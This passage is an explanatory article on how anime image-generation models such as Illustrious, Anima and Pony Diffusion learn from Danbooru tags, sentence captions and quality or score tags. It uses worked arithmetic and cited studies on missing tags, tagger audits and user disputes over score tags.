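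Both methods weight the whole picture, so the model also learns more about the girl and the background in a rare artist's picture. Mistakes can also gain weight, because under the formula a misspelled tag that appears on only one picture contributes about 12, more than any correct tag that appears on two or more.

Neither team reports training the same model without the weights. Ossa and colleagues found that their model worked well with guidance between 3.5 and 5, compared with the usual 7.5 for SDXL, which they take as a sign of better labels. But they had also changed the noise levels and what the network predicts, and used more computing than SDXL's original training. Rodrigo González and colleagues show a pair of pictures in which changing "pink hair" to "blue hair" altered only the hair. Both are common tags, so the pair gives little evidence about rare ones.

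Larger batches may also help. A batch is the group of images a model processes before each update to its weights. Park and colleagues say that larger batches made learning rare tags more stable and reduced forgetting. A tag on one picture in 10,000 appears about once every 78 updates with batches of 128 images, and about once every 20 with batches of 512. With the larger batches, the model goes through fewer updates in which it could forget the tag before seeing it again.

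### Mixing tags with sentences

By 2026, an anime model might train on other forms of text besides tag lists. Illustrious had already added sentences in version 1.1. For the drawing of Remilia Scarlet, the sentences include details missing from the printed tags, such as her high heels and the pink and black colors of her ruffled skirt.

Anima also mixed tags and sentences, and the user who imitated its training used four forms: tags alone, sentences alone, tags followed by sentences, and sentences followed by tags. The user's code can also shuffle the sentences within a caption, as other programs shuffle tags. But sentences depend on one another more than tags do. If "She has a shy expression" comes before the sentence that introduces the girl, the encoder has no earlier word to connect with "she".

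In Anima's format, the March 7th drawing might become:

*newest, good quality, highres, safe, 1girl, march 7th (hunt) (honkai: star rail), march 7th (honkai: star rail), honkai: star rail, @youtho, cat, holding, pink hair, tripod, two side up, snow, holding tripod*

CircleStone Labs warns that an artist's name has very little effect without the "@". A name's position in a fixed tag list helps show that it belongs to an artist, but a name can appear anywhere in a sentence, where the "@" marks it. Tags should be lowercase, with spaces instead of underscores except in score tags such as "score_7", while names in sentences should keep their usual capital letters.

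Danbooru and Gelbooru, another large anime booru, sometimes use different tags for the same thing. In those cases, CircleStone Labs advises using Gelbooru's tags, probably because the training text used them. Someone who looks up a tag in Danbooru's wiki may therefore choose a word that rarely appeared in Anima's training text.

Leaving out the space after a comma can change how a text encoder splits the next tag. *Request to add a note regarding prompt tokenization*, a user's post on Anima's forum, points out that some word pieces in the model's Qwen-3 encoder consist of a comma and the letter after it. If someone types "hat,scarf", the encoder may split off ",s" and leave "carf".

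Developers also differ on whether to retrain the part that interprets the text. Park and colleagues trained Illustrious's CLIP encoders along with the image network, so the encoders store some of what the model learned about tags. They advise others against doing this without a large dataset, because the encoders may lose what they learned earlier. Anima has a built-in adapter between its language model and its image network. CircleStone Labs says this adapter holds "a surprising amount of knowledge" and is easy to damage, and it tells people who make LoRAs, which are add-on files, to leave the adapter unchanged.

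### Labels for datasets and scores

Anima was trained on several million anime images and about 800,000 other artistic images. Those 800,000 images came from DeviantArt, a site where artists post their work, and ye-pop, a version of the web dataset LAION-POP. The text for each one starts with a line containing "deviantart" or "ye-pop", followed by an optional line with the title or alt-text, and then a description.

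These labels serve a similar purpose to Illustrious's filler strings, but users can type them by name. The network can associate an oil-painting look with "ye-pop" rather than with the anime tags, and a user who wants that look can start a prompt with the label. CircleStone Labs says it added the two datasets to make styles and content more varied, but it gives no comparison with a version that lacks the labels.

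Anima's score tags have their own dropout rate. In a forum post about a preview version, *Potential selection bias in the dataset scoring pipeline (ai-generated tag behavior)*, VOIDER worried that the scoring model favored images with an AI-generated look. The developer replied that it had only labeled images already in the dataset and had not selected any, and that the score tags had 50% dropout, which made them optional. VOIDER answered that dropout could make the problem worse, because a high-scoring image would appear without its score tag half the time and Anima might learn its look as part of the default style.

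That is true, but low-scoring images lose their score tags just as often. Without a score tag, the model should therefore lean toward the dataset's overall mix of styles, and the look VOIDER dislikes would dominate only if it were already common there. Other users in the thread disagreed about whether putting "score_9" in the negative prompt made pictures more realistic. VOIDER proposed a direct test, training the model on the same images without any score tags.

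### When the tags and the sentences disagree

Combining two descriptions of a picture creates a new problem, because they can contradict each other. *AniMatrix* (2026), which describes an anime video model, gives the example of tags that ask for a close-up while the sentences describe a wide landscape. The model takes tags and sentences through separate channels. During training, the program randomly supplies both, only one or neither, with tags alone 10% of the time. A user can then set the strength of each:

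guided prediction = neither + s₁ × (sentences − neither) + s₂ × (both − sentences)

Each word in the formula stands for the network's prediction with that text. Suppose the network predicts 0.20 with neither sentences nor tags, 0.30 with the sentences and 0.33 with both. With s₁ and s₂ both at 5, the result is 0.20 + 0.50 + 0.15 = 0.85. The last term measures only what the tags add to the sentences. Raising s₂ to 10 doubles that term to 0.30 and brings the result to 1.00.

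A captioning model can also write the sentences from the tags. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) includes instructions for a captioning model that receives the picture and its tags and has to "weave them into natural prose".

Because of Danbooru's implications, the March 7th post has one tag for her Hunt outfit and another for the character in any outfit. A captioning model could mistake these for two people, so under the instructions it should treat names with a common root as the same person and use the most detailed one that matches the picture. If a picture of one person has names with different roots, the model should name only the character who stands out most.

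Developers can also leave the training text alone and convert the user's prompt instead. *Lens* (2026) gives instructions for a program that rewrites prompts before they reach an image model. The program must turn a list of tags into sentences, treat each tag as a requirement and preserve exact counts such as "2girls". It must not guess at a copyrighted character from general tags, so "1girl, pink hair, tripod" should not become the character March 7th. The instructions also protect the tag "cowboy shot", which means a view from head to mid-thigh but could be misread as a request for a cowboy.

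People who make adapters face the same choice on a smaller scale. In a forum thread, *Strategy for captioning for Anima and captioning tools*, a user who had trained a few Anima adapters on sentences found that a style adapter worked with either tags or sentences in the prompt, but an adapter for a more complex concept worked much better with sentences. That fits with how training works, but it is one person's experience.

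## What missing and inconsistent tags teach a model

The training text contains only what volunteers typed, however a developer arranges the tags. Volunteers leave out a great deal, and they don't always choose consistently between tags that overlap in meaning. The most detailed public account of these faults comes from a hobbyist called Grio43, who in 2026 released OppaiOracle, a tagger trained on about 5.9 million anime images with Danbooru tags.

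### An audit of 5.9 million images

According to Grio43, a typical image has about 28 tags, while a careful person would give it 50 or more without using rare ones. In spot checks, the developer often raised an image's count from about 40 tags to more than 60 just by tagging common things in plain view.

The first figure is plausible because the 2018 snapshot of Danbooru had about the same average. The second is one person's judgment, with no published sample and no second reviewer. It also depends on what the tags are for. Danbooru removes its "tagme" request once a post reaches 30 tags, so by the site's own standard an image with 28 is nearly finished. That may be enough for searching, but a model gets no signal that the list is incomplete. Even if the right number were 40, an image with 28 would be missing 30% of its tags.

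To find errors, Grio43 ran an existing tagger over the collection and reviewed cases where its tags differed from the volunteers', then removed about 300,000 tags and added about 1 million. With 5.9 million images and 28 tags each, the collection has about 165 million tags, so the 1.3 million corrections come to about 0.8% of them, well below the developer's estimate of roughly 3%. If the average image lacks 22 tags, about 130 million are missing, and the additions supplied less than 1% of those.

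Grio43 estimates that fewer than 5% of the corrections are wrong, which still allows for up to 65,000 errors. A bigger limitation is that the existing tagger reproduced many of the volunteers' habits. Where both made the same mistake, their tags matched, so nothing prompted a review.

Research on music provides an independent check on this pattern. Choi, Fazekas and colleagues (2017) studied song tags written by users of the site Last.fm in *The Effects of Noisy Labels on Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. For each of four tags, they listened to 50 tracks with the tag and 50 without it. On average, 3.5% of the tagged tracks were tagged wrongly, and 42.5% of the untagged tracks should have had the tag.

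Users had tagged 1.4% of tracks with "guitar", yet the researchers heard a guitar in about two thirds of a separate random sample. "Female vocalists" was on six times as many tracks as "male vocalists", although male voices were far more common. People apparently tag what seems worth mentioning. Danbooru's volunteers follow stricter rules and probably omit fewer tags, so the music figures support the direction of Grio43's estimate but not its size.

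### Why a perfect tagger would score 0.5

A tagger gives each tag a probability, and standard training treats every absent tag as a "no". Suppose volunteers tag half of all visible scarves, and choose which half at random. For images with a scarf, the average training error is

error = −r · ln(p) − (1 − r) · ln(1 − p)

where p is the tagger's score for "scarf" and r is the share of visible scarves that volunteers tagged. The error is smallest when p equals r. A tagger that recognized every scarf perfectly would therefore still give each one a score of 0.5.

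Choi and colleagues' estimates imply that users applied the tag "guitar" to only about 2% of the tracks that contain one, so the ideal score for such a track would be about 0.02. A low score can mean that something is absent or that people seldom mention it. The demo page for a later version of the tagger, *OppaiOracle experimental-X1.1*, warns that its scores are "not calibrated certainty".

The tags that volunteers omit tend to follow a pattern. If volunteers skip small scarves, a tagger can learn to score large scarves high and small ones low. A similar effect may explain why the music tagger that Choi and colleagues trained did worse than random guessing when they compared its "guitar" scores with what they had heard themselves. It had probably learned which kinds of tracks people label "guitar" rather than which tracks contain a guitar.

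### Why very common tags scored worse than rare ones

OppaiOracle had lower average precision on very common tags than on rare ones, even though more examples usually help a model. To calculate average precision for a tag, a program ranks the test images by the tagger's score for that tag and checks how near the top the images with the tag come, with 1 as a perfect result.

| Images with the tag | OppaiOracle V1 | OppaiOracle V1.1 |
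|---|---|---|
| 500–999 | 0.589 | 0.645 |
| 1,000–5,000 | 0.598 | 0.656 |
| 5,000–10,000 | 0.535 | 0.595 |
| More than 10,000 | 0.542 | 0.606 |

Grio43 blames missing tags in the test set. When the tagger finds a scarf that no volunteer tagged, the test counts it as a mistake. If half the scarves lack the tag, even a perfect tagger will mix tagged and untagged scarves at the top of its ranking, and its average precision will be about 0.5. This would produce the pattern in the table if volunteers omit common tags more often than rare ones. That is plausible, because adding "holding tripod" makes a rare picture easier to find, while tagging one more picture "shirt" helps hardly anyone.

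Grio43 concentrated the corrections on rare tags and took the 296,056 test images from the corrected collection. The test labels for rare tags were therefore more complete, which could instead explain the result.

Results for another tagger, *danbooru-tagger-v1*, give some reason to take the rival explanation seriously. This tagger did better on the more common tags. On 11,639 newer posts, tags with more than 10,000 training examples averaged 0.471, and those with 1,000 to 10,000 averaged 0.383. The two taggers differ in too many ways for this comparison to settle the question, but it does show that the odd result is not a general property of Danbooru tags.

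The music research favors Grio43's explanation. Choi and colleagues found almost no relation between a tag's popularity and how well taggers predicted it. Among the four tags they checked by ear, those that people applied more readily tended to have higher scores. Testing OppaiOracle on images with complete, hand-written tag lists would show how much each factor contributes, and Grio43 plans to build a set of such images for the next version.

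Missing tags in a test set can also hide a lack of progress. Grio43 stopped training V1.1 after six of 15 planned passes through the data, out of concern that the model would start to memorize the volunteers' omissions. That would raise its score on a test with the same omissions without making it better at recognizing things.

### What a missing tag does to a generator

In *Volunteers wanted*, a post on Anima's forum, Grio43 claims that the concepts that confuse the tagger also confuse Anima, Illustrious and other models trained on Danbooru. The claim is based on the developer's own experience, and the post gives no measurements.

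The two kinds of model also learn differently from a missing tag. If a picture shows a girl in a scarf but its text doesn't mention the scarf, a generator learns that such text sometimes goes with scarves. It never receives a list of absent tags.

Suppose 20 of every 100 images show a scarf and volunteers tag half of them. Ten images have the tag. Of the other 90, ten still show a scarf, or about 11%. In general,

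share of untagged images with the thing = q(1 − r) / (1 − qr)

where q is the share of all images that show it and r is the share of those that volunteers tagged. With q at 20%:

| Scarves that volunteers tag | Images with the tag, out of 100 | Untagged images that show a scarf |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18 | 2 of 82 (2%) |
| 50% | 10 | 10 of 90 (11%) |
| 25% | 5 | 15 of 95 (16%) |

Leaving "scarf" out of a prompt therefore does not exclude scarves. Tag dropout adds to the effect. If a program keeps an ordinary tag 60% of the time, as the Illustrious recipe appears to for a 28-tag picture, only six of the 20 scarves are mentioned in the text, and 14 of the 94 texts without "scarf" (15%) are paired with a picture that contains one. This share also depends on the rest of the prompt. It would be higher for a prompt with "snow", because scarves are more common in snowy scenes.

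A model can still learn what "scarf" means, because nearly every image with that tag does show one. With enough tagged examples, a generator should still draw a scarf when prompted. The same missing tags can therefore make a tagger miss scarves and a generator add them unasked. *Volunteers wanted* emphasizes more the danger that models fail to learn concepts volunteers seldom tag. This should matter mostly for rare tags, where losing half the examples leaves few to learn from.

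Measurements from other datasets support the arithmetic. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) compared images from Stable Diffusion, a general-purpose model, with the web images it was trained on. Of the training images with "engineer" in the caption, 25% showed women. The share was 40% when the caption mentioned gender and 10% when it did not. Prompts that did not mention gender also produced 10% women.

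The match was looser across all 62 occupations in the study. Generated pictures were on average 12.6 percentage points further from an even gender split than the training images. Counting only training images whose captions had no gender words reduced the gap to 8.7 points, and choosing images with captions worded like the prompts reduced it to 4.4. Details missing from the captions explain a good part of the gap, but Seshadri and colleagues could not account for all of it.

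Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2025), in *Positive-Unlabeled Diffusion Models for Preventing Sensitive Data Generation*, trained small models on images without text. In each training set, about 9% of the images belonged to an unwanted class, mixed unlabeled into a wanted one, such as animals among vehicles. The unwanted class made up between 8% and 24% of the images the models generated. An unlabeled class therefore reappears in the output, sometimes well above its share of the training data.

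Wrong text seems to do more harm than missing text. Cheng, Patel and Yang (2024), in *Precision or Recall?*, fine-tuned a generator on about 8,000 photographs with captions written by people. They made the captions longer by adding descriptions of up to three parts of the picture, and had a language model introduce mistakes into some of them. They then scored how well the generator followed prompts about colors, shapes, textures, positions and interactions:

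| Training captions | Correct | With mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.320 | 0.238 |
| With three added descriptions | 0.347 | 0.300 |

In one experiment, short correct captions worked better than long ones with mistakes, even though the long ones were nearly three times as long. By analogy, a wrong tag probably does more harm than a missing one, but Danbooru seems to have many more missing tags than wrong ones. The experiment compared whole captions, so we can't use it to estimate how many omissions do as much harm as one mistake.

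### Tags that shade into one another

Some of the mistakes come from tags with no clear boundary, many of them color tags. According to Grio43, the cleaning caught obvious errors, such as bright yellow eyes tagged "blue eyes", but aqua eyes still turn up under "aqua", "blue" and "green". Yellow also overlaps with orange and red. People judge these colors by eye and disagree about where one ends and the next begins, so no numerical color threshold can sort the images.

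Hair length is continuous, but Danbooru divides it into five steps, from "very short hair" to "very long hair". Volunteers are least consistent with the two longest, and similar hair appears under either tag. They also confuse the neckwear tags "bow", "bowtie", "ribbon", "ascot" and "necktie" with one another, even though a bowtie and an ascot, unlike hair lengths, are distinct objects.

A simple example shows what this does to a generator. Imagine that blue eyes and aqua eyes are equally common, and volunteers swap the two tags on a quarter of the images. At one point in a very noisy image, the correct prediction might average 0.20 for blue eyes and 0.40 for aqua. The network learns the average for each tag:

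- "blue eyes": 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.25
- "aqua eyes": 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.35

The difference between the tags falls from 0.20 to 0.10. Replacing one word with the other in a prompt then has less effect, and some pictures will have the wrong color. If volunteers swapped the tags half the time, the difference would disappear.

Researchers have tested generators on mislabeled images, though mostly with a few clear-cut classes. *Label-Noise Robust Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that wrong labels lower image quality and make images match their labels less closely. A training method that allowed for label errors also improved results on standard datasets without deliberately added errors, which suggests that those datasets already contained some.

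*Robust Learning of Diffusion Models with Extremely Noisy Conditions* (2025) includes experiments in which 20% or 40% of labels were changed to a similar class, which is closer to the neckwear problem. But swapping one kind of animal for another still differs from dividing hair length into steps, where two careful people can disagree about the same picture. For the color and length tags in anime generators, the evidence so far is users' experience and the reasoning above.

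### Learning the character instead of the concept

When a few characters account for most of a tag's images, a model may learn those characters instead of the concept. A severe case in Illustrious was "doctor", which is both a profession and a character's name. Park and colleagues report that one meaning completely covered the other. The problem can also arise when a tag has only one meaning, as when only one girl wears a particular hat in the training pictures.

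The best measurements come from general-purpose models. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether prompts could produce 50 well-known characters without naming them. The prompt "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Mario. In Playground v2.5, the model studied most closely, prompts that named the characters produced about 60% of them, and 60-word descriptions without names produced about 48%.

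To find the words that worked best, they then ranked candidate words for each character by how often each word appeared in the same web caption as the character's name. The top 20 words produced more characters than the 60-word descriptions did. Ordinary words had become associated with the characters they usually accompanied, as one would expect from the tagger's faults.

Danbooru tag lists should encourage the same behavior, since pictures of a character tend to repeat the same hair, eye and clothing tags. The lists also usually include the character's name, which should reduce the problem as long as dropout does not remove it. Nobody has published a similar count for an anime model.

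Grio43 considers this kind of confusion very hard to fix during training without images chosen to separate the concept from the characters.

### Training around the gaps

A developer can leave the tags as they are and change how the model learns from them. Most research on this concerns classifiers. *Seeing Beyond the Obvious* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the main approaches: infer missing labels from those that usually occur with them, let the model propose labels for its own training images, change the error formula so that a false "no" does less harm, or get labels from a second model that connects images and text.

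Jin and colleagues study an extreme case in which each photograph has a label only for its most prominent object. Their method replaces the "no" for every other object with a number between 0 and 1. For each photograph, an earlier version of the model picks the unlabeled object to which it gives the highest confidence score, and CLIP checks whether the picture fits that word. The accepted examples provide a second reference for what the object looks like, and the method raises the number for objects that fit this reference better than the original one. The researchers report better results than earlier methods.

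Jin and colleagues found that handbags that were the most prominent object in a photograph differed systematically from those that were not, probably in size, angle and surroundings. Labeled examples are therefore a biased sample of the objects their labels name. A generator that learns "handbag" mainly from such pictures might draw handbags too large or too central, although Jin and colleagues did not test generators.

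Takahashi and colleagues did, with a method based on subtraction. Unlabeled images are a mixture of wanted and unwanted ones. If β is the unwanted share, then

wanted = (unlabeled − β × unwanted) / (1 − β)

A small set of labeled unwanted images supplies the second term, so nobody has to find every unwanted image in the main collection. On one set of vehicle photographs with hidden animals, ordinary training produced animals in 17.6% of pictures, and the subtraction method reduced this to 5.6%. Training the model to avoid the labeled animals while treating all the other images as clean produced animals in 17.8%. The subtraction method made image quality slightly worse on some datasets.

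The method needs an estimate of β, and it assumes that the labeled examples look like the hidden ones. That assumption held in these experiments, but the handbag example suggests that it often wouldn't hold for tags. Subtracting pictures tagged "scarf" might remove the prominent scarves from the output and leave the small ones.

Changing the error formula has its own drawbacks. OppaiOracle used a formula that gives absent tags less influence. In *Volunteers wanted*, Grio43 says this helps the model with rare tags but makes it worse at telling similar tags apart, and plans to return to the standard formula.

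### What repair costs

Correcting the tags directly is slow. In *Progress for next model*, Grio43 reports another 500,000 corrections. Most were additions, because the first round had already removed most of the obvious errors. *Volunteers wanted* puts the total at about 2 million and estimates that the current light pass will take two to three more months of solo work. Adding all of the roughly 130 million missing tags by hand, at one second per tag, would take about 36,000 hours, or 18 years of full-time work.

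Labeling a small set of images very carefully takes less work. *Volunteers wanted* estimates that it takes at least 100 images per tag to begin separating two confused tags, and 500 to 600 to introduce a concept that Danbooru lacks. Grio43 has generated about 12,000 images to help with the worst tags, but a person still has to check and tag each one. At 100 images per tag, these images would cover at most 120 tags, while the latest OppaiOracle has 14,994.

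The careful set can also help find errors in the main collection. *Volunteers wanted* describes training the tagger further on the careful set, using it to find wrongly tagged images, correcting those tags, and then returning to an earlier version of the tagger and training it again. The return to an earlier version is necessary because training on a small set can make the tagger worse at other things.

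Some developers reduce the number of distinctions instead. *Transfer Learning for Pose Estimation of Illustrated Characters* (2021) found that choosing Danbooru tags by frequency brought in redundant tags and disagreements between volunteers, so it used the site's wiki to write a rulebook of clearer tag groups. A user who replied to *Volunteers wanted* was similarly considering merging "very long hair" into "long hair" to make a tagger more accurate. The merged tag is more reliable, but users can no longer use it to prompt for the longer hair. Other developers replace the tags with captions written by a model, as *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* did for about 11.3 million Danbooru images.

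Grio43 credits the corrected data for OppaiOracle's strong results. OppaiOracle scored 0.646 on a measure that combines missed and false tags, while the best of an older family of taggers scored 0.477. But the scores come from different tests, and OppaiOracle is larger than several of the other taggers. A cleaner comparison would be to train one generator on the original tags and another on the corrected ones, then give both the same prompts, but Grio43 has not reported doing this.

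## Quality tags and what they measure

Besides tags that describe a picture, developers add quality tags that grade it, such as "masterpiece" or "score_9". A program assigns these tags using site votes or a model trained on human ratings. Users then include them in prompts, hoping for better-looking pictures.

### From votes to words

Danbooru's users vote on pictures, which gives each post a score. For Illustrious, Park and colleagues ranked pictures by score and cut the ranking into six bands:

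| Quality tag | Position in the ranking, from the bottom | Share of pictures |
|---|---|---|
| worst quality | up to about 8% | 8% |
| bad quality | 8–20% | 12% |
| average quality | 20–60% | 40% |
| good quality | 60–82% | 22% |
| best quality | 82–92% | 10% |
| masterpiece | above 92% | 8% |

Park and colleagues at first overlooked that scores drifted over the years and differed between ratings (the labels for how explicit a picture is). They then switched to ranking within moving windows, which compares each picture with similar posts rather than the whole collection. Suppose a score of 20 beat 90% of posts in 2012 but only 40% in 2022. With windows, a 2012 drawing with 20 points gets "best quality", while a 2022 drawing with the same score gets "average quality". They do not say how wide the windows were.

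The windows correct only for age and rating. Users also vote for characters they like, regardless of the quality of the drawing, so popular characters can still be overrepresented in the top band. *Animagine XL 3.1*, which describes another anime model, also bases quality tags on score and rating, and doesn't correct for character popularity either.

The same word can also stand for different judgments. Illustrious has only one scale, with "masterpiece" at the top. NovelAI's *Tagging* describes two scales, one for quality (from "worst quality" to "best quality") and one for how pleasing a picture looks (from "very displeasing" upward). In version 4.5 of the company's model, "masterpiece" belongs to the second scale.

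### One person's taste, copied by a model

The grades in Pony Diffusion, a family of models best known for cartoon and furry characters, started with one person, the developer who goes by AstraliteHeart. AstraliteHeart had used site scores in early versions and found them unreliable. According to *What is score_9 and how to use it in Pony Diffusion*, explicit pictures tended to score higher, and a score of 100 could be in the top 1% on one site and average on another.

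Training only on good pictures would not have worked either, because many characters and objects have too few of them. The developer therefore graded a sample by hand and trained a model to grade the rest:

1. Use site scores to pick about 20,000 images of varying quality, in styles from sketches to 3D renders.
2. Grade each one from 1 to 5.
3. Run the images through CLIP, and train a small network to predict the grade from the numbers CLIP produces.
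4. Run this scorer on the whole collection, keep the better images, and convert their scores into tags. The best images get "score_9", slightly weaker ones "score_8", and so on.

In *Towards Pony Diffusion V7*, AstraliteHeart reports narrowing about 10 million images to 2.6 million for version 6. Hand-graded images set the standard for the training set, with about one graded image for every 130 training images.

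CLIP was a sensible starting point because it had already learned from web captions which pictures people call "masterpiece" or "hd". It was weaker on ponies and furry characters, so the developer added the grades. The resulting tags combine AstraliteHeart's taste with the habits of the people who wrote CLIP's captions. PurpleSmartAI's *Pony Diffusion V6*, the company's page for the model, says that the ranking follows the author's personal preferences.

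### The long string in V6

In version 5, "score_8" meant only the band from 80% to 90%. For V6, AstraliteHeart wanted users to be able to ask for anything at 80% or above, and changed the labels:

| Score | Label in version 5 | Label in V6 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and above | score_9 | score_9, followed by five "up" tags, from score_8_up down to score_4_up |
| 80–90% | score_8 | score_8, followed by four "up" tags, from score_7_up down to score_4_up |

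The model was supposed to learn each tag separately, so that "score_8_up" would work alone. Instead it learned to associate the whole string of tags with good pictures. The developer compares this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from the people around it.

The labels made this mistake likely. In training, "score_9" always appeared with the same five tags, so the model had no examples to show what "score_9" meant in a prompt without them.

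V6 took about three months to train, and the developer noticed the problem more than halfway through. Switching to shorter tags then had little effect. PurpleSmartAI therefore tells users to begin prompts with all six tags, because "score_9" alone has a much weaker effect.

The labels also go no lower than 4, because the developer left the worst images out when selecting the training data. Putting "score_4" in a negative prompt therefore pushes the picture away from the weakest images the model was trained on, which were still fairly good.

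### What changed in V7

V7 went back to one score tag per image and used about 10 million images, selected from more than 30 million. AstraliteHeart also tried to replace the scorer. *Towards Pony Diffusion V7, going with the flow* reports that one type of network began to rank certain poses highly in any picture after training on a few good examples of them. Newer versions of CLIP did worse than the one used for V6, so AstraliteHeart kept the old version and added 10,000 ratings, mainly to cover photorealistic images.

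The simpler tag was weak. *Long path to V7 and beyond* reports that score tags could not override the rest of the prompt. Other style instructions had the same problem, and the word "portrait" produced a photographic look whatever the style tags. *Captioning and prompting primer for V7* says the scores are "no longer very impactful" when a prompt also describes the style.

The developer suspects several causes, including the switch from CLIP to T5 as the text encoder. V6's scorer and SDXL's text encoder had used the same version of CLIP, which may have made the score tags easier to learn. V7 also trained on one long caption per image, and a score tag is only a small part of that caption. Because the base model, encoder and captions all changed between V6 and V7, it is impossible to tell from comparing the two which change weakened the tags.

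V7 also has tags for controlling style, such as "style_cluster_430". A network trained to recognize artists sorted the images into 2,048 groups by look, and the developer kept about 1,800 of them, each with its own tag. In *Feedback after release*, a user calls these tags very powerful but complains that nobody has documented them, and says that attractive pictures were easier to make with V6.

### "Trending on artstation"

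Before score tags became common, users of general-purpose models added phrases of praise from the web to their prompts. One was "trending on artstation", which refers to ArtStation, a site where artists, many of them in the games industry, show their portfolios. Captions that mention the site presumably accompanied a lot of polished digital art, so the phrase could work as a quality tag even though no developer had planned it. *What is in a Text-to-Image Prompt* (2023), which sorted the keywords in 72,980 prompts, lists the phrase with "masterpiece" and "award-winning" under "Reception/Popularity".

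Pavlichenko and Ustalov (2022), in *Best Prompts for Text-to-Image Models and How to Find Them*, tested such phrases on Stable Diffusion. They took the 100 most popular keywords and had a program try out combinations, keeping and mixing the most successful. Paid raters compared pictures made from the same description with different keywords. Of 56 combinations, where 56 is the best possible rank, the average ranks were:

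| Keywords | 60 descriptions used in the search | 12 new descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 5.4 |
| The 15 most popular | 14.3 | 12.5 |
| Best combination from the search | 43.6 | 38.0 |

Popular keywords were better than none but far from the best. The winning combination included "trending on artstation", but the researchers estimated that "colorful background" mattered most. That phrase describes something visible, and raters may simply have liked brighter pictures. Ranks also do not show how much better one set looked than another.

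Hao, Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*, trained a language model to rewrite prompts. For comparison, they also added fixed groups of three popular phrases to prompts from three sources. They scored the results as

reward = gain in aesthetic score + min(20 × match − 5.6, 0)

The aesthetic score comes from a predictor that, like Pony's, uses CLIP embeddings and was trained on human ratings. "Match" is CLIP's measure of how well the pictures fit the original prompt. A match below 0.28 lowers the reward; a match of 0.26, for example, lowers it by 0.4 points. An unchanged prompt has no aesthetic gain, so its reward is zero or negative.

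These are the average rewards for COCO, a set of plain captions for everyday photographs:

| Phrases added | Reward |
|---|---|
| none | −0.38 |
| digital painting, intricate, fantasy | −0.20 |
| artstation, highly detailed, elegant | −0.24 |
| 8k, trending on artstation, concept art | −0.29 |
| digital art, 8k, intricate | −0.32 |
| illustration, smooth, octane render | −0.33 |
| highly detailed, elegant, smooth | −0.41 |

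Five of the six groups raised the reward, and one lowered it slightly. The best group raised it by 0.18 here and by 0.38 on prompts from Lexica, a gallery of AI pictures, but by only 0.14 on DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts from Stable Diffusion users. The rewritten prompts did much better, with a reward of 0.10 on COCO, which suggests that the right phrases depend on the subject.

On DiffusionDB, the phrases that users had added themselves raised the average predicted aesthetic score from 5.47 to 5.87. But the pictures followed the plain description slightly less closely, and the match score fell from 0.28 to 0.26.

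Both experiments used early versions of Stable Diffusion, and prompting habits have changed since. McCormack, Llano and colleagues (2024), in *No Longer Trending on Artstation*, found that "trending on artstation" was the fourth most common phrase in Stable Diffusion prompts from 2022, with a frequency of 8.39%. In prompts for Midjourney, another image generator, it fell from 2.51% in mid-2022 to below 1.12% in late 2023 and dropped out of the top ten. They think the main reason is that early guides to Stable Diffusion recommended such phrases and newer models do not need them. Midjourney's users also changed between the two samples, the first of which covered fewer than 1,700 people and the second more than 34,000.

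### Why a quality tag brings a style with it

A model learns how pictures tagged "masterpiece" differ from other pictures, and quality is only one of the differences. Adding the tag to a prompt can therefore change more than the picture's quality, which is usually all the user wants to change.

Suppose 20% of all training pictures have glossy shading, but 60% of those tagged "masterpiece" do. A model that learned this perfectly would make 60% of its pictures glossy when given that tag alone. Guidance then exaggerates the difference. In an idealized form, which real programs follow only roughly, it changes the share of each kind of picture in proportion to

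(share with the tag)^s / (share overall)^(s − 1)

where s is the guidance weight. With s at 2, glossy pictures get 0.6² / 0.2 = 1.8 and the others get 0.4² / 0.8 = 0.2. That makes 90% of the pictures glossy, although the user never asked for gloss.

The traits that high-scoring pictures share depend on the scorer. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) examined the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which developers used to choose training images for Stable Diffusion. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) summarizes the result by saying that the predictor "could be more accurately described as a measure of photorealism". Most of the human-rated images used to train it were photographs.

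*CityAesthetics*, an anime scorer, is instead meant to give photographs a score of 0%. Its author also lists unintended biases: the scorer favors characters with animal ears, tends to reject male characters and does not work on landscapes. If a developer used it to label training images, "high quality" would partly come to mean female characters with animal ears.

AstraliteHeart describes a similar fault in CLIP, which can rate pictures with odd contrast and plastic-looking shading as good-looking. The developer considers CLIP one of the main reasons so many early AI pictures looked that way.

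A quality tag can also conflict with an artist's name. Suppose an artist has 100 pictures in the training set, two of them tagged "score_9". The tag also appears on a great many pictures by other people, so adding it to a prompt with the artist's name is likely to shift the image toward the look those pictures share. NovelAI's *Tutorial* suggests turning off the program's automatic quality tags when prompting for a particular art style.

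### The dispute over Anima's score tags

Anima has both kinds of quality tag. CircleStone Labs based the tags from "worst quality" to "masterpiece" on human scores, and those from "score_1" to "score_9" on Pony V7's scorer. CircleStone Labs recommends starting prompts with "masterpiece, best quality, score_7, safe".

Some users wanted the Pony tags removed. In *Pony scoring system concerns*, shiboishi argued that the tags overpower artist tags and spoil the intended shading. shiboishi also argued that they tie good anatomy and composition to an artificial look, so "score_9" produces all three, while "score_6" reduces the artificial look but makes the anatomy worse. Another user in the thread objected that the tags take up room in a small model and that Danbooru's wiki does not define them, so people can learn what they do only by trial and error.

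VOIDER, who had raised the concern that the scorer favored AI-looking pictures, also ran a test. Pictures made with "ai-generated" in the prompt scored consistently higher than pictures made with it in the negative prompt, both on Pony V7's scorer and on another called Waifu Scorer. The developer checked the training set and found 230 images tagged "ai-generated", which the developer considered too few to matter. VOIDER replied that the larger problem was untagged AI art, which is hard to check for because a tag search would miss it.

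Other users disagreed about how strong the effect was. One wrote that "score_9" kills the model's own style, and another that score tags have no great influence on style or quality. A third found that images looked most artificial when score tags were combined with recent year tags such as "year 2025". These are impressions from small sets of pictures, and at least one person was testing a modified version of Anima.

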